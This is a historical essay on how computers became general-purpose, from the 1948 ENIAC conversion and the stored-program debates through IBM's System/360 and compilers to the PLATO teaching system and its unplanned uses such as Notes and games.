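To branch, a program first stored the number of the line it might jump to in one of the control accumulators. A later instruction checked accumulator 15 and, if the number there was positive, replaced the current line number with the stored one. A program could now have as many branches as would fit on the switches. A program that used repeated subtraction to find the largest number dividing both 48 and 36 took only a few lines.

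Nicholas Metropolis, a physicist from Los Alamos, began the conversion on 29 March 1948 and had 79 instructions working by 6 April. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, helped him run the simulation. The first successful demonstration came on 12 April and the first real run on 17 April, but faults kept stopping the machine. On 28 April Metropolis slowed its clock from 100,000 pulses a second to 60,000, and it became reliable almost at once. The simulation finished on 10 May. The second version of the simulation had about 840 instructions.

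### What the conversion cost and saved

The conversion increased the time for an addition from 200 microseconds to 1,200 at full clock speed, and to 2,000 at the speed Metropolis had to use. ENIAC could also no longer do several additions at once. But reading or punching a card took 0.6 seconds, as long as 500 additions at 1,200 microseconds each, so the slower arithmetic often didn't limit the speed of simulations that used many cards.

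In return, the staff no longer had to design a network of cables for every problem. Instead they turned switches, of which there were about 3,600 for programs and constants. At three seconds a switch, one person could set them all in three hours. The entire program was visible on the switches, so anyone who found an error could correct it on the spot.

ENIAC's record of use also supports the conversion. The Monte Carlo simulation was the thirteenth problem the machine had tackled since the end of 1945, and by August 1952 it had tackled about 75 in the new style. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because ENIAC spent part of the earlier period in pieces while the Army moved it to Maryland. A dispute in 1949 is better evidence that users preferred a slower ENIAC that could change jobs easily to a faster one wired for the Army's original purpose. Somebody ordered the staff to restore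 the old wiring so that ENIAC could run ballistics problems it already had set-ups for. Von Neumann protested that changing over twice would take too long, and the staff ignored the order.

Haigh and Priestley describe later computers as fixed-program machines at the lowest level, like Atanasoff's. The one program in their wiring repeatedly fetches an instruction, works out what it means and carries it out. This description fits the converted ENIAC exactly. Turing's universal machine had a rule table that never changed for the same reason. ENIAC's users made it easier to switch between tasks by wiring it only to fetch and carry out instructions.

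### A design with fewer parts

The new style of programming came from plans for ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, which von Neumann set out in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945). Only his name was on it, which infuriated Eckert and Mauchly, because they had worked out much of the design with him.

The design began from ENIAC's biggest weakness, its memory. About 11,000 of ENIAC's almost 18,000 vacuum tubes did nothing but store 200 digits, or 55 tubes per digit. Eckert had found a much cheaper method, the mercury delay line. A crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turns electrical pulses into sound, which travels slowly through the liquid. A second crystal at the other end turns the sound back into pulses, and a circuit cleans them up and returns them to the start. A train of digits can keep circulating with only a few vacuum tubes. Von Neumann's report called for about 400 times as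 much electronic memory as ENIAC had.

With that much fast memory, there was no reason to keep instructions anywhere else. Eckert pointed out in 1946 that some problems need long programs and little data, while others need the reverse. If programs and data share one memory, the designer does not have to guess the right balance, and each user can divide the space to suit the job.

The report's design also eliminated duplicate parts. Every ENIAC accumulator had its own circuits for addition, while EDVAC was to have one adder and do one operation at a time. This separated memory from arithmetic, as Babbage had done with his store and mill, but electronics was fast enough to make up for the lack of simultaneous operations.

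The new design also removed ENIAC's dedicated units for counting loops and looking up tables, and its adapters for branching. A program could do all of this with ordinary instructions that referred to numbered places in memory. Von Neumann took the idea so far that his report had no conditional branch instruction. A program would branch by calculating where to go next and writing the answer into one of its own jump instructions. The engineers who built such machines soon added a conditional branch instruction, which made programs shorter and easier to correct.

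The first machine of this type to work was the Manchester Baby, a small test model. On 21 June 1948 it ran a 17-line program that took 52 minutes to find the largest proper factor of 2<sup>18</sup>, which was already known. EDSAC, at Cambridge, ran its first programs on 6 May 1949, and scientists used it for nine years. It had about 3,000 vacuum tubes, a sixth as many as ENIAC. It took 1,500 microseconds to do an addition, longer than even the converted ENIAC. The new design's advantage was that a university could afford to build such a machine, keep it running and use it for whatever problems came in.

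### Three ideas under one name

Historians usually call EDSAC and related machines stored-program computers, and many treat the stored program as what separates modern computers from earlier machines. They disagree about what the term means. Taken literally, it excludes very few machines, since every program has to be stored somewhere, even if only on tape.

Haigh, Priestley and Rope could not find the phrase "stored program" in any publication of the 1940s. Von Neumann's report does not contain the word "program". The earliest use they found is in a 1949 IBM proposal for an experimental machine that could take instructions from a plugboard or from its memory, and the engineers needed a name for the instructions held in memory. The term became important only in the 1970s, when pioneers and historians were arguing over who had built the first computer and could call a machine the "first stored-program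 computer" without settling that argument.

Haigh and colleagues argue that the phrase "stored program" now covers three separate ideas from the 1945 report. The first, which they call the modern code paradigm, is to write a program as a sequence of coded instructions in numbered places, with jumps from one place to another. The second, usually called the von Neumann architecture, is to divide the machine into memory, control and a single arithmetic unit. The third is to build the hardware as a binary, fully electronic machine with a large fast memory and as few other parts as possible.

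Engineers at the time separated these ideas, which is the strongest evidence for treating them as distinct. The converted ENIAC used the new kind of code but had nothing like the new hardware. The ARC, a British machine, used the new code and architecture but was built from relays. Turing's design for the ACE, at the National Physical Laboratory, combined EDVAC-style hardware with a very different form of instruction.

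The distinction also clears up the argument over whether ENIAC or the Baby came first. The operators' log shows that the converted ENIAC was working about ten weeks before the Baby, although many histories put the conversion in September 1948. But unlike the Baby, ENIAC could only read its program, not change it. Metropolis proposed calling ENIAC the first computer with a read-only stored program. Shustek (2016), in *Programming the ENIAC*, points out that many of today's small processors, which everyone accepts as computers, also keep their programs in memory they cannot alter.

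Alterable memory matters to generality for a more practical reason. A computer that can write to its program memory can load its next program by itself, from a tape for example, whereas ENIAC's staff had to enter each new program on the switches by hand. Later, the same ability allowed computers to translate programs written in more convenient languages and to run operating systems, neither of which von Neumann anticipated in his report.

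Many writers trace the stored program to Turing, whose universal machine kept rules and data on the same tape. Haigh and colleagues found that the people who built computers in the 1940s rarely referred to his theory and talked mostly about vacuum tubes, memory and set-up time. But in a 1947 lecture, which the logician Martin Davis quotes in *Universality Is Ubiquitous*, Turing himself called digital computers practical versions of his universal machine. Von Neumann had read Turing's paper before the war, and a colleague later recalled that he gave Turing credit for the fundamental idea. How much the paper shaped the 1945 design is still disputed.

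### Universal after the fact

Logicians and computer scientists have since argued that most of the earlier machines were universal. Davis lists such claims for the Analytical Engine, the Z3, Colossus, the Harvard Mark I and ENIAC. If these claims are right, universality is not what made the later machines modern.

The Z3 had no conditional branch, which makes it look like the least promising of these machines, but Rojas (1998), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, proved that it could be universal without one. The program runs on an endless loop of tape, with a section for everything the machine might have to do. The machine carries out every section on every round, but the program is written so that only one section has any effect.

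Suppose that a section replaces the number a with a − b. Rojas gives each section a switch, t, which is 0 if the section should count and 1 if it should not. The instruction then becomes

new a = a × t + (a − b) × (1 − t)

If a is 48 and b is 36, setting t to 0 gives 12, which is what the section is meant to compute. Setting t to 1 gives 48, because the machine does the subtraction but discards the result.

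The program also has to calculate t without a branch. Say the sections are numbered, and z is the number of the one that should count. In section i, the program squares z − i to get d and divides d by d − 0.001. If z and i are equal, d is 0 and so is the answer. If they differ by 1, the answer is 1 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.001. Larger differences give answers even closer to 1. To remove the excess, the program adds 65,536 and subtracts it again. The Z3 kept only a limited number of digits, so the addition loses the fraction and the subtraction leaves exactly 1.

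To imitate a Turing machine, the Z3 must also read whichever square is under the head. Its instructions could refer only to fixed places in the store, such as "load number 12", and not to a place the program had just calculated. Rojas therefore includes a section of the program for every place that might be needed, and the machine reads them all and keeps only the value it needs. The program also needs a way to stop, since a loop of tape has no end. The Z3 halted when it met an undefined calculation such as 0 ÷ 0, so Rojas numbers the imitated machine's final state 0 and has the program divide 0 by the state number on every round, which stops the Z3 when it reaches that state.

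Rojas explains that this works because multiplication and division consist of small repeated steps, and the Z3's circuits made a decision at each one. His formulas let a programmer use these built-in branches.

He also admits that the method causes a "terrible slowdown" and that nobody would have programmed the Z3 this way. By a rough count, each section needs about ten arithmetic operations to read one number and keep or discard it. Looking up one number among 64 would therefore take about 640 operations, which is more than ten minutes at the Z3's usual speed, and a Turing machine needs several look-ups for every step. The program tape would also have to grow with the memory. The proof assumes a store big enough for the imitated machine's tape and rules, but the real Z3 held 64 numbers.

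The argument that Colossus was universal departs even further from the real machine. Wells (2003) reported in *The Architecture of Colossus, the first PC* that a universal Turing machine could have run on a cluster of the ten Colossi that existed by the end of the war. He later suggested that one Colossus might be enough with an added tape punch and controller. Nobody at Bletchley Park connected ten Colossi or had any reason to. Jack Good, a codebreaker who had used the machines, recalled that a Colossus could almost multiply two numbers but would run out of time. Wells himself doubted that Colossus was a general-purpose, stored-program machine.

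These results concern what a machine's parts could do in some arrangement, given enough memory and time. Universality takes so little machinery that, as Davis stresses, the only demanding requirement is unlimited memory, which no real machine has. The Z3 shares this property with every modern computer, so universality cannot explain why the Z3 ran only a handful of test calculations while modern computers run almost everything. ENIAC's supporters call it universal even in its original form, yet its users still thought it worth giving up five-sixths of its speed at addition to make it easier to program.

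Von Neumann and his colleagues saw this by 1946, when they wrote in a report quoted by Davis that it is easy to show by logic that a suitable code can control any sequence of operations. They called the practical matters the "really decisive considerations" in choosing a code: simple equipment, clear application to important problems, and speed. Aiken, whose Mark I is also on Davis's list, was slower to see that one design could serve very different purposes. As late as 1956 he said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence I have ever encountered".

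## One machine for science and business, 1946 to 1964

In a lecture in London on 20 February 1947, Turing argued that a single machine could do the work of all others. Programmers could handle "by pure paper work" many details that normally required special circuits, such as converting numbers between decimal, for people, and binary, for his planned computer, the ACE. A small binary calculator would need a converter that might be larger than the calculator itself, while the ACE would need only a program that fitted in two extra memory tubes. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote more broadly that the "office work" of programming a universal machine would replace the engineering of different machines for different jobs.

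Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that, "considerations of speed apart", there was no need to design new machines for new processes. Speed was why manufacturers went on selling different kinds of computer to scientists and businesses until 1964.

### How many computers a country needs

A country might need very few computers if each one can do every job. Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory, drew this conclusion in 1946, after the mathematician Max Newman had asked the Royal Society for money to build a computer in Manchester. According to the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2009), Darwin opposed the grant because he thought the ACE would be enough for the whole country. In his lecture, Turing estimated that the ACE would do the work of about 10,000 human computers, and suggested that distant users could share it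 by controlling it over a telephone line, with equipment costing a few hundred pounds.

Douglas Hartree, the physicist to whom people usually attribute the low estimate, supported the Manchester grant when the Royal Society consulted him as well as Darwin. He had built a differential analyser in Manchester and had used ENIAC in 1946. His well-known remark dates from about 1950 and survives in two versions. In one, he said Britain had computers in Cambridge, Manchester and the National Physical Laboratory, and ought to have one more in Scotland. In the other, which the website Aldermary reproduces, he told Vivian Bowden that the three machines "then being built" could do all the calculations the country would ever need. The engineering firm Ferranti had hired Bowden in 1950 to sell its computers. Bowden misremembered at least one detail, since Cambridge's EDSAC had been running since 1949,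 but in both versions Hartree expected very little demand.

His estimate was reasonable if the amount of calculation stayed the same. According to Ferranti's sales text, reproduced in the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Universal Electronic Computer*, a person with a desk calculator took a day to do 500 long multiplications, and the Ferranti machine took two seconds. At that rate, one computer could match 14,400 people in an eight-hour day, and three could match more than 43,000. The IEEE Computer Society's *Bertram Vivian Bowden* reports that the market for Ferranti's computers was unknown and that people assumed only qualified mathematicians could operate one.

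Much of the new demand came from offices, and Hartree had helped to start it. In 1947 he introduced the catering firm J. Lyons to the EDSAC team. Lyons then built its own version of EDSAC, the Lyons Electronic Office (LEO), and used it for office work from late 1951, beginning with calculating the value of goods from its bakeries.

### Bills and differential equations

In a 1955 lecture in Darmstadt, four years after LEO began operating, Aiken made his remark about the "amazing coincidence" of one design serving both differential equations and department-store bills. *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) gives the date of the lecture, while Ceruzzi's *Bessie*, a history of the Harvard Mark I, gives 1956, when the text appeared in print.

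At IBM's 1951 computation seminar, speakers had described using the company's Card-Programmed Calculator both for tables of loan repayments and for the roots of polynomial equations. Aiken was therefore wrong if he meant that no machine could do both business and scientific work. But Copeland (2004), in *Unfair to Aiken*, argues that later writers misread the remark because they left out its context. In a passage that Cook quotes, Copeland explains that Aiken was comparing scientific computing, which involved little data and complex processing, with business computing, which involved a lot of data and fairly simple processing. Aiken thought that a machine designed for scientific computing would be far from ideal for business.

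Converting numbers between decimal and binary took up a larger share of the work in business than in science. Suppose a shop wants to add $12.95 to a customer's balance, and a punched card holds the digits 1, 2, 9 and 5. A binary machine has to build the number one digit at a time, multiplying by ten and adding the next digit to get 1, 12, 129 and finally 1,295. After a single addition, it must repeatedly divide the new balance by ten to recover the decimal digits for printing. A decimal machine skips these steps. In a long scientific calculation, hundreds of multiplications may follow each number that goes in, so conversion time hardly matters, and binary circuits are simpler and faster. Aiken preferred decimal machines even for science because they avoided conversion, according to Times Higher Education's *Harvard pioneer of digital frontiers*. Maurice Wilkes, who led the EDSAC team, disagreed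 with him.

Scientists and businesses also stored different kinds of data. A physicist's quantities could be extremely large or small, so scientists wanted long numbers or floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number's digits separately from the position of its decimal point. Businesses needed only two decimal places, but they also had to store names, addresses and part numbers of varying lengths.

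Businesses needed faster input and output too. Turing had chosen ordinary punched-card equipment for the ACE, which he thought quick enough for what he called the interesting cases, "where the calculation is long and the result concise". For a payroll, the computer must instead read a record for each employee, do a few sums and print a payslip. A faster processor helps little if it spends most of its time waiting for the next card.

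LEO therefore used EDSAC's logic but needed much more equipment around it. *LEO and English Electric* records a January 1950 estimate of up to £16,000 for the pilot machine's auxiliary equipment. In 1945, Turing had estimated £11,200 for the entire ACE, which *Turing's Zeitgeist* (Carpenter and Doran, 2014) cites as an early example of the computer industry's habit of hopelessly underestimating costs.

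### IBM's two lines

IBM designed separate large computers for the two markets:

| | IBM 701 | IBM 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1952 | 1953 |
| Main customers | Aircraft companies, weapons laboratories, government agencies | Accounts departments of large companies |
| Smallest item a program could fetch | Half of a 36-digit binary word | One letter, decimal digit or symbol |
| Length of a number | Fixed | As long as the job required |
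| Main successors | 704, 709, 7090 | 705, 7080 |

Both lines were programmable and, given enough memory, universal. An engineer could have done stress calculations on a 702, and a clerk could have run a payroll on a 701, but either would have paid for circuits that did not suit the job and waited longer for the results.

The separation became expensive as IBM added more machines. IBM sold more than 10,000 of its 1401, a small business computer from 1959. A few somewhat larger machines could also run the 1401's programs, but a company that moved up to one of IBM's big computers, such as the 7080, had to rewrite them. Since it had to rewrite them anyway, it could just as easily switch to another manufacturer. IBM also had to write basic software, train staff and design attachments for each line of computers.

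Scientific and business customers were also becoming harder to tell apart. Businesses had started to use mathematical forecasting, and engineers had large files of test results to process. Programs that translated other programs worked mostly on letters and symbols, even when the program being translated was for physics. In December 1961, an internal IBM committee recommended replacing all the company's computer lines with a single family of compatible machines.

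### One instruction set, several machines

IBM announced System/360 on 7 April 1964 and named it after the 360 degrees of a circle because it was meant for every kind of user. Gene Amdahl, Gerrit Blaauw and Frederick Brooks described the design in *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (1964). Brooks had been one of Aiken's students. The fastest of the six models was about fifty times as fast as the slowest. A program written for one model could run on any other that had enough memory and the right attachments.

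The basic unit of memory was the byte, a group of eight binary digits that could hold one letter or two decimal digits. Four bytes made a binary word for scientific or general use. The instruction set, the full list of operations a program can use, covered binary, decimal and floating-point arithmetic, and could also move and compare text of varying length. IBM still offered different options for the two markets. It called the basic instructions plus decimal arithmetic the "commercial" set, and the basic instructions plus floating-point arithmetic the "scientific" set. The "universal" set combined both and added memory protection.

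The models shared an instruction set but had very different circuits. The largest model's adder could add two 32-digit binary numbers at once. The small Model 30's adder could handle only eight digits at a time, so it added the numbers in four pieces, carrying from each to the next. The programmer wrote the same "add" instruction for both models.

The Model 30 worked out these smaller steps with microcode, a permanent program inside the processor. Each line of microcode opens or closes particular paths between the processor's parts. When a customer's program called for an addition, the microcode fetched a byte of each number, sent both through the adder, saved the answer and moved on to the next pair. The converted ENIAC had done something similar with fixed wiring. Carpenter and Doran find a simple form of microcode in Turing's 1945 design for the ACE, but the best-known early example is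 EDSAC 2, which the Cambridge team completed in the late 1950s. The Model 30 stored its microcode on plastic cards the size of ordinary punched cards, so engineers could correct an error by punching a new card.

Microcode also let IBM's customers keep their old programs. Any universal machine can imitate another, but a program that does this needs many instructions for each one it imitates, so it usually runs far too slowly for a business. IBM gave the Model 30 a second set of microcode that carried out the 1401's instructions directly. This method, which IBM called emulation, ran the old programs at least as fast as the 1401 had. Larger models did the same for the 7090. Customers could therefore replace their machines without having to rewrite their programs.

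Competition made this urgent. In December 1963, Honeywell announced a computer similar to the 1401, along with a program called Liberator that converted 1401 programs to run on it. Honeywell received hundreds of orders within weeks.

Scientists gained less from System/360 than businesses did. Its floating-point numbers used base 16, which could reduce a result's accuracy by up to three bits, so some calculations needed double-length numbers. The fastest computer of the period, the Control Data 6600, also came out in 1964. It was built for science, with 60-bit words and no decimal arithmetic, and weapons laboratories bought it. IBM itself soon offered the Model 44, a version of System/360 for scientists that left out some business instructions. One design could serve most customers well, but those who needed the fastest arithmetic still had reason to buy a specialised machine.

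### Where the work went

Turing's lecture described the new office work. One section would check a customer's problem, then another would prepare the instructions, many of them "off the shelf". Mathematicians would plan the programs and "efficient librarian types" would keep them in order. Turing predicted that a computer could take over a technique once it became routine. He thought programmers might resist this by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

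Part of this routine work was soon done by compilers, programs that translate formulas and near-English statements into a computer's own instructions. For Babbage's example, (ab + c)d, a scientist could write X = (A\*B + C)\*D, and the compiler would choose the instructions and memory locations. In 1954, Tony Brooker produced an early compiler, called Autocode, for the Ferranti Mark 1. The University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story* reports that most programmers preferred it even though it slowed the machine down considerably. ENIAC's users had also accepted a slower machine in 1948 in return for easier programming.

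John Backus, who led the team that wrote IBM's FORTRAN compiler for the 704, reported in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1978) that in 1954 the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer. Between a quarter and a half of the machine's time went on finding errors, so programming and debugging could account for three-quarters of the cost of running a centre. Backus expected that share to rise as computers became cheaper.

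*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then programmed a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found the faulty statement, rewrote it and got the correct answer. The programmer estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and would not have made the program noticeably faster. This was one favourable case chosen by the people who had built the compiler, but FORTRAN's popularity with users of the 704 suggests that the saving in time was real.

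Compilers also made programs less dependent on particular machines. In December 1960, two teams ran nearly the same program, written in the business language COBOL, on computers from two manufacturers, RCA and Remington Rand. Grace Hopper, whom the Computer History Museum credits with work on early languages, especially COBOL, had once programmed Aiken's Mark I. The division Aiken described continued in these languages, since COBOL suited files and bills while FORTRAN suited equations. IBM introduced a third language, PL/I, to cover both kinds of work on System/360, but it never replaced the other two.

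Each program now took less work to write, but people wanted many more programs, and larger ones. Brooks estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that the operating system for System/360, which scheduled jobs and managed the machine's memory and attached devices, took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. IBM spent about $5 billion on the System/360 family, roughly $500 million of it on software. That share understates the work software required, because most of the $5 billion went on factories and on machines to rent out, and customers had to write most of their own programs.

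Users' budgets are a better guide to the total. Barry Boehm, in *Software and Its Impact* (1973), estimated that the US Air Force was spending $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year on software, about three times as much as on hardware. Software therefore made up about three-quarters of the combined cost, the same share that Backus gave for 1954. But Boehm's much-copied graph shows software's share rising from less than a fifth in 1955, which is hard to reconcile with Backus's account. They were describing different organisations and may have counted different things. The evidence that software was a large share of the cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that the share rose steeply.

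### Whether generality made computing cheap

The economist William Nordhaus traced the fall in the cost of arithmetic from clerks with pencils to modern processors, using the speed of each method at standard operations and the cost of the machine and its operators. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he found that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001 it grew by an average of 55 per cent a year, so the amount of computing a dollar could buy rose about eightyfold each decade. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he estimated the total gain over manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the measure.

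The break in the 1940s came just as computers became both electronic and general-purpose, so the series alone can't separate the two causes, but machines with only one of these properties can help. IBM's 601 punched-card machine multiplied numbers with electromechanical parts. The 603, which IBM brought out in 1946, did the same job with vacuum tubes and was no more general. Ceruzzi reports that it multiplied about a hundred times as fast. The Harvard Mark I was programmable but not electronic, and took about six seconds per multiplication. The Ferranti machine, which was both, did about 250 multiplications a second, some 1,500 times as fast as the Mark I.

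Making a machine easier to program did not speed up its arithmetic, and in ENIAC's case slowed it down. EDSAC was far cheaper to build than the original ENIAC, but it did slightly fewer additions a second per vacuum tube, even when only one of ENIAC's accumulators was adding. The break in Nordhaus's series therefore came mainly from electronics. Generality probably helped sustain the improvement, because manufacturers could spread the cost of a better design over customers who used the machines for very different work.

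Nordhaus's series also omits much of the intended benefit of generality, because it measures the price of an operation rather than of a finished job. A firm that wanted to run its payroll on a computer also had to pay for the program. On Backus's figures, a free computer would have cut the cost of a computing centre in 1954 by at most half, because the centre would still have had to pay its programmers.

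## PLATO: a teaching system that became a general one, 1960 to 1985

By 1964 IBM could sell one design of computer to both scientists and businesses, but most of its users never touched it. They handed their punched cards to a computer centre and came back later for the printout. PLATO, a teaching system that engineers at the University of Illinois began in 1960, gave students a keyboard and a screen connected directly to a large computer.

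The first version of PLATO was a program for ILLIAC I, a stored-program computer that had done the university's research calculations since 1952. The computer was therefore already general-purpose, and PLATO used it for teaching, a job for which people had built special devices. Once hundreds of people had access to PLATO, they found other uses for it.

### Teaching machines

Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, built a teaching machine in the 1920s. It showed a multiple-choice question in a window and had four keys, one for each answer. In its testing mode, it counted the right answers and moved to the next question after every key press. A lever switched it to a teaching mode, in which the question stayed in the window until the student pressed the right key.

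B. F. Skinner, a psychologist at Harvard, thought students should produce an answer instead of recognising one. With one of his machines from the 1950s, the student read a sentence with a gap and wrote the missing word on a strip of paper. Moving a lever then revealed the correct answer and slid a clear cover over the student's word, which the student could still read but no longer change. Skinner wrote his lessons in steps so small that students would nearly always be right, because he believed immediate confirmation made them learn.

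A teacher could use either machine for a new subject by changing the paper, much as an operator could set Kelvin's tide predictor for a new port. But the teaching method was built into the mechanism. Pressey's machine could not take a written answer, and Skinner's took one but could not read it. Neither could give a student an explanation of the particular mistake they had made.

### From one terminal to twenty

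The first PLATO terminal consisted of a used television set, a set of keys and a storage tube, which held the picture. Donald Bitzer, an electrical engineer, built the equipment, and Peter Braunfeld wrote the program. The program drew text and diagrams on the screen, checked what the student typed and chose what to show next, so changing the teaching method required only a new program.

The whole laboratory had only an hour or two a day on ILLIAC I. When the laboratory bought a faster computer, the Control Data 1604, the PLATO group first used a program that made the new machine imitate the old one. This program ran at about ILLIAC's speed, but the group could use its existing programs for more hours a day.

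PLATO II added a second terminal in 1961, so it needed time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. This works because people at a keyboard spend most of their time reading and thinking. PLATO III, which began in 1963, eventually had about 70 terminals in university departments, schools and a hospital, but only 20 could be used at once because the 1604 had to calculate every dot on every screen.

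M. D. Bitzer, Donald's wife, directed a PLATO III course in maternity nursing. Students looked after simulated patients and could ask for more information, look up a term or request help whenever they wanted, which Pressey's and Skinner's machines did not allow. *The PLATO system* (Driscoll, 1987), a dissertation on how PLATO spread, reports that the nursing students learned the material in less time than control groups and performed just as well.

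### A screen that kept its own picture

PLATO III could not grow much further because each terminal needed its own storage tube at the central computer and its own video link. So Bitzer and his colleagues invented the plasma display, a flat panel with a tiny pocket of gas at every point where a vertical wire crosses a horizontal one. A pulse along both wires lights the gas, and a weaker voltage across the whole panel keeps it glowing until another pulse puts it out. Since the panel stores its own picture, the computer has to send only the changes.

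The panel was 512 dots wide and 512 dots high, so it took nine bits to give a dot's horizontal position and nine more to give its vertical position. The engineers sent data in groups of 20 bits, made up of these 18, one to detect errors, and one to mark the group as either a picture or a control signal. The 18 bits could instead encode three letters of six bits each. An ordinary telephone line could carry 60 groups a second, or 180 letters.

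The panel was also transparent, so a projector behind it could add photographs. A grid of infrared beams across the front detected where a finger touched the screen, which let children who could not yet type answer by pointing.

The university obtained a much larger Control Data computer for PLATO IV, the version that used these terminals. Main memory was too expensive to hold every student's lesson, so the system kept most lessons in a slower store that cost about a tenth as much. When a student pressed a key, the computer copied that student's lesson and records into main memory, worked out the response, copied everything back and moved on to the next student. *Demonstration of the PLATO IV Computer-Based Education System* (Slattow, 1977), the laboratory's final report to the National Science Foundation, gives an average response time of about 0.2 seconds. Each student needed about 2,000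 instructions a second, so 500 students needed a million instructions a second. The system grew from ten terminals in January 1972 to about 950 in 1976, of which up to 500 were active at once.

### Lessons that teachers could write

Teachers wrote lessons in TUTOR, a programming language designed by Paul Tenczar and first used in 1967. Each line has a command and, usually, some text or a number for it to act on. A short lesson in the style of TUTOR might look like this:

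| Command | Text or number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| unit | divisor | Starts a new screen called "divisor" |
| at | 510 | Moves to line 5, column 10 |
| write | What is the largest number that divides both 48 and 36? | Shows the question |
| arrow | 810 | Puts a prompt on line 8 and waits for an answer |
| answer | 12 | Accepts 12 as correct |
| write | Right. | Appears only after 12 |
| wrong | 144 | Recognises 144 as a mistake |
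| write | You have found a number that 48 and 36 both divide. | Appears only after 144 |
| wrong | 6 | Recognises 6 as a mistake |
| write | 6 divides both, but so does a larger number. | Appears only after 6 |

If a student types 144, the computer compares it with 12, finds no match, and then compares it with the next possibility, which does match. It marks the answer wrong, shows the comment and waits for another attempt. If the student types 9, which the teacher did not foresee, the screen shows only "no". A student who types 12 can go on to the next unit.

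Like Pressey's machine in its teaching mode, the lesson requires the student to get the answer right before moving on, but the teacher can change this rule by editing a few lines. TUTOR also had commands for arithmetic, drawing and jumping to another unit if a result met some condition. A teacher could use these to have the computer pick two numbers at random, find the largest number that divides both by repeated subtraction, and compare the student's answer with the result. So although TUTOR was made for lessons, it was general enough for almost any program that fitted on the system.

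A Ford Foundation officer who examined PLATO in 1970 reported that people could do useful work in TUTOR after a few hours' training. By 1976 more than 2,000 people were preparing material. But many of the community college teachers who were supposed to write their own lessons had little interest in doing so, and the project had to hire programmers to help them. TUTOR made programming much easier, but somebody still had to work out what a good lesson was. Outside reviewers complained in 1973 that some lessons had too much text on the screen and that others were useful only to the teacher who had designed them.

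### Notes, Talkomatic and games

The Illinois staff kept reports of system faults in a text file that anyone could edit, and occasionally somebody deleted everything in it. In 1973 Tenczar asked David Woolley, a 17-year-old student who worked as a programmer, for something safer. Woolley's *PLATO* (1994) describes the program he wrote, Notes, which added the date and the writer's name to each message and allowed up to 63 replies, so people could discuss a reported fault. Notes opened on 7 August 1973 with separate areas for announcements, questions and everything else. From 1976 any group could have its own area, and people soon set up public ones for films, religion and science fiction.

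Doug Brown wrote Talkomatic in the autumn of 1973. It divided the screen into strips, one for each of up to five people, and showed every letter as its writer typed it. Strangers used it to chat and flirt, and their combined use soon exceeded 40 hours a day. PLATO gained private mail in 1974.

Multi-player games had appeared even earlier, with a two-player space battle in the late 1960s. They worked because several users' programs could read and write the same area of memory. When one player moved a ship, that player's program stored the new position, and the other player's program read it and redrew the ship. The designers wanted a fast response to each key for lessons, and this also suited games. Most of the games' authors were unpaid.

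Woolley gives figures for the Illinois system from September 1978 to May 1985:

| Use | Hours |
|---|---|
| All uses | 10 million |
| Notes | 3.35 million |
| All games (estimate) | About 2 million |
| Avatar, a dungeon game | About 600,000 |
| Empire, a game based on *Star Trek* | About 300,000 |

Woolley thinks that interaction between people accounted for at least half of all PLATO use. This is plausible, since Notes and games make up more than half of the total even without mail and chat, for which no figures exist. However, some of the games were for one player, and people spent some of their time in Notes discussing lessons. Illinois also accounted for only about a quarter of PLATO use worldwide, by Woolley's guess, and people at company training centres may have spent less time on games.

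None of these uses needed a new kind of terminal or computer. A school with a thousand of Skinner's machines could not have turned them into a mail system. Slattow called the result a new medium that nobody had anticipated when the project began, and listed mail, entertainment, research calculations and financial advice among its services.

Alan Kay and Adele Goldberg, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, generalised this idea in *Personal Dynamic Media* (1977). Kay had seen an early plasma panel at Illinois in 1968, which encouraged him to imagine a computer the size of a notebook. He and Goldberg argued that a computer can simulate anything that someone can describe in enough detail, including a book, a paintbrush or a musical instrument. They called it a "metamedium", a medium that can imitate other media and also respond to its user. Their examples included a drawing program built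 by a child and a music notation system built by a musician.

Their argument extends Turing's universal machine from calculations to media, but only if the means of display and control are good enough. A computer that can in principle imitate a book may still be unpleasant to read on. PLATO often fell short of this condition. Its screen showed orange dots on black, and programs could hardly scroll text, so Woolley had to limit each message in Notes to 20 lines.

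### What the students learned

The National Science Foundation gave PLATO IV $5 million, later raised to $8 million, and paid the Educational Testing Service about $2 million more to evaluate it. The evaluators and the Illinois group disagreed from the start. The evaluators wanted to know if students learned more with PLATO, while the Illinois group wanted PLATO judged as a means of delivering lessons, whatever their quality. Authors were still rewriting the lessons during the trial.

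Appel and Murphy's *Evaluation of the Plato IV Computer-Based Education System in the Community College* (1977) reports a comparison of classes that used PLATO with classes that did not, in accounting, biology, chemistry, English and mathematics. Students took tests before and after the courses, and both students and teachers were surveyed. Teachers could use PLATO as much or as little as they liked. According to Driscoll, PLATO had no significant effect on how much students learned or how many dropped out, but students and teachers liked it. Creative Computing (1976) reported an earlier survey of 42 instructors and about 500 students, most of whom were fairly positive about PLATO.

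The lack of an effect on learning may reflect how little time students spent on PLATO. About 21,000 college students received 97,000 hours of instruction on it, or less than five hours each on average. Even very good lessons might not change the result of a whole course in that time.

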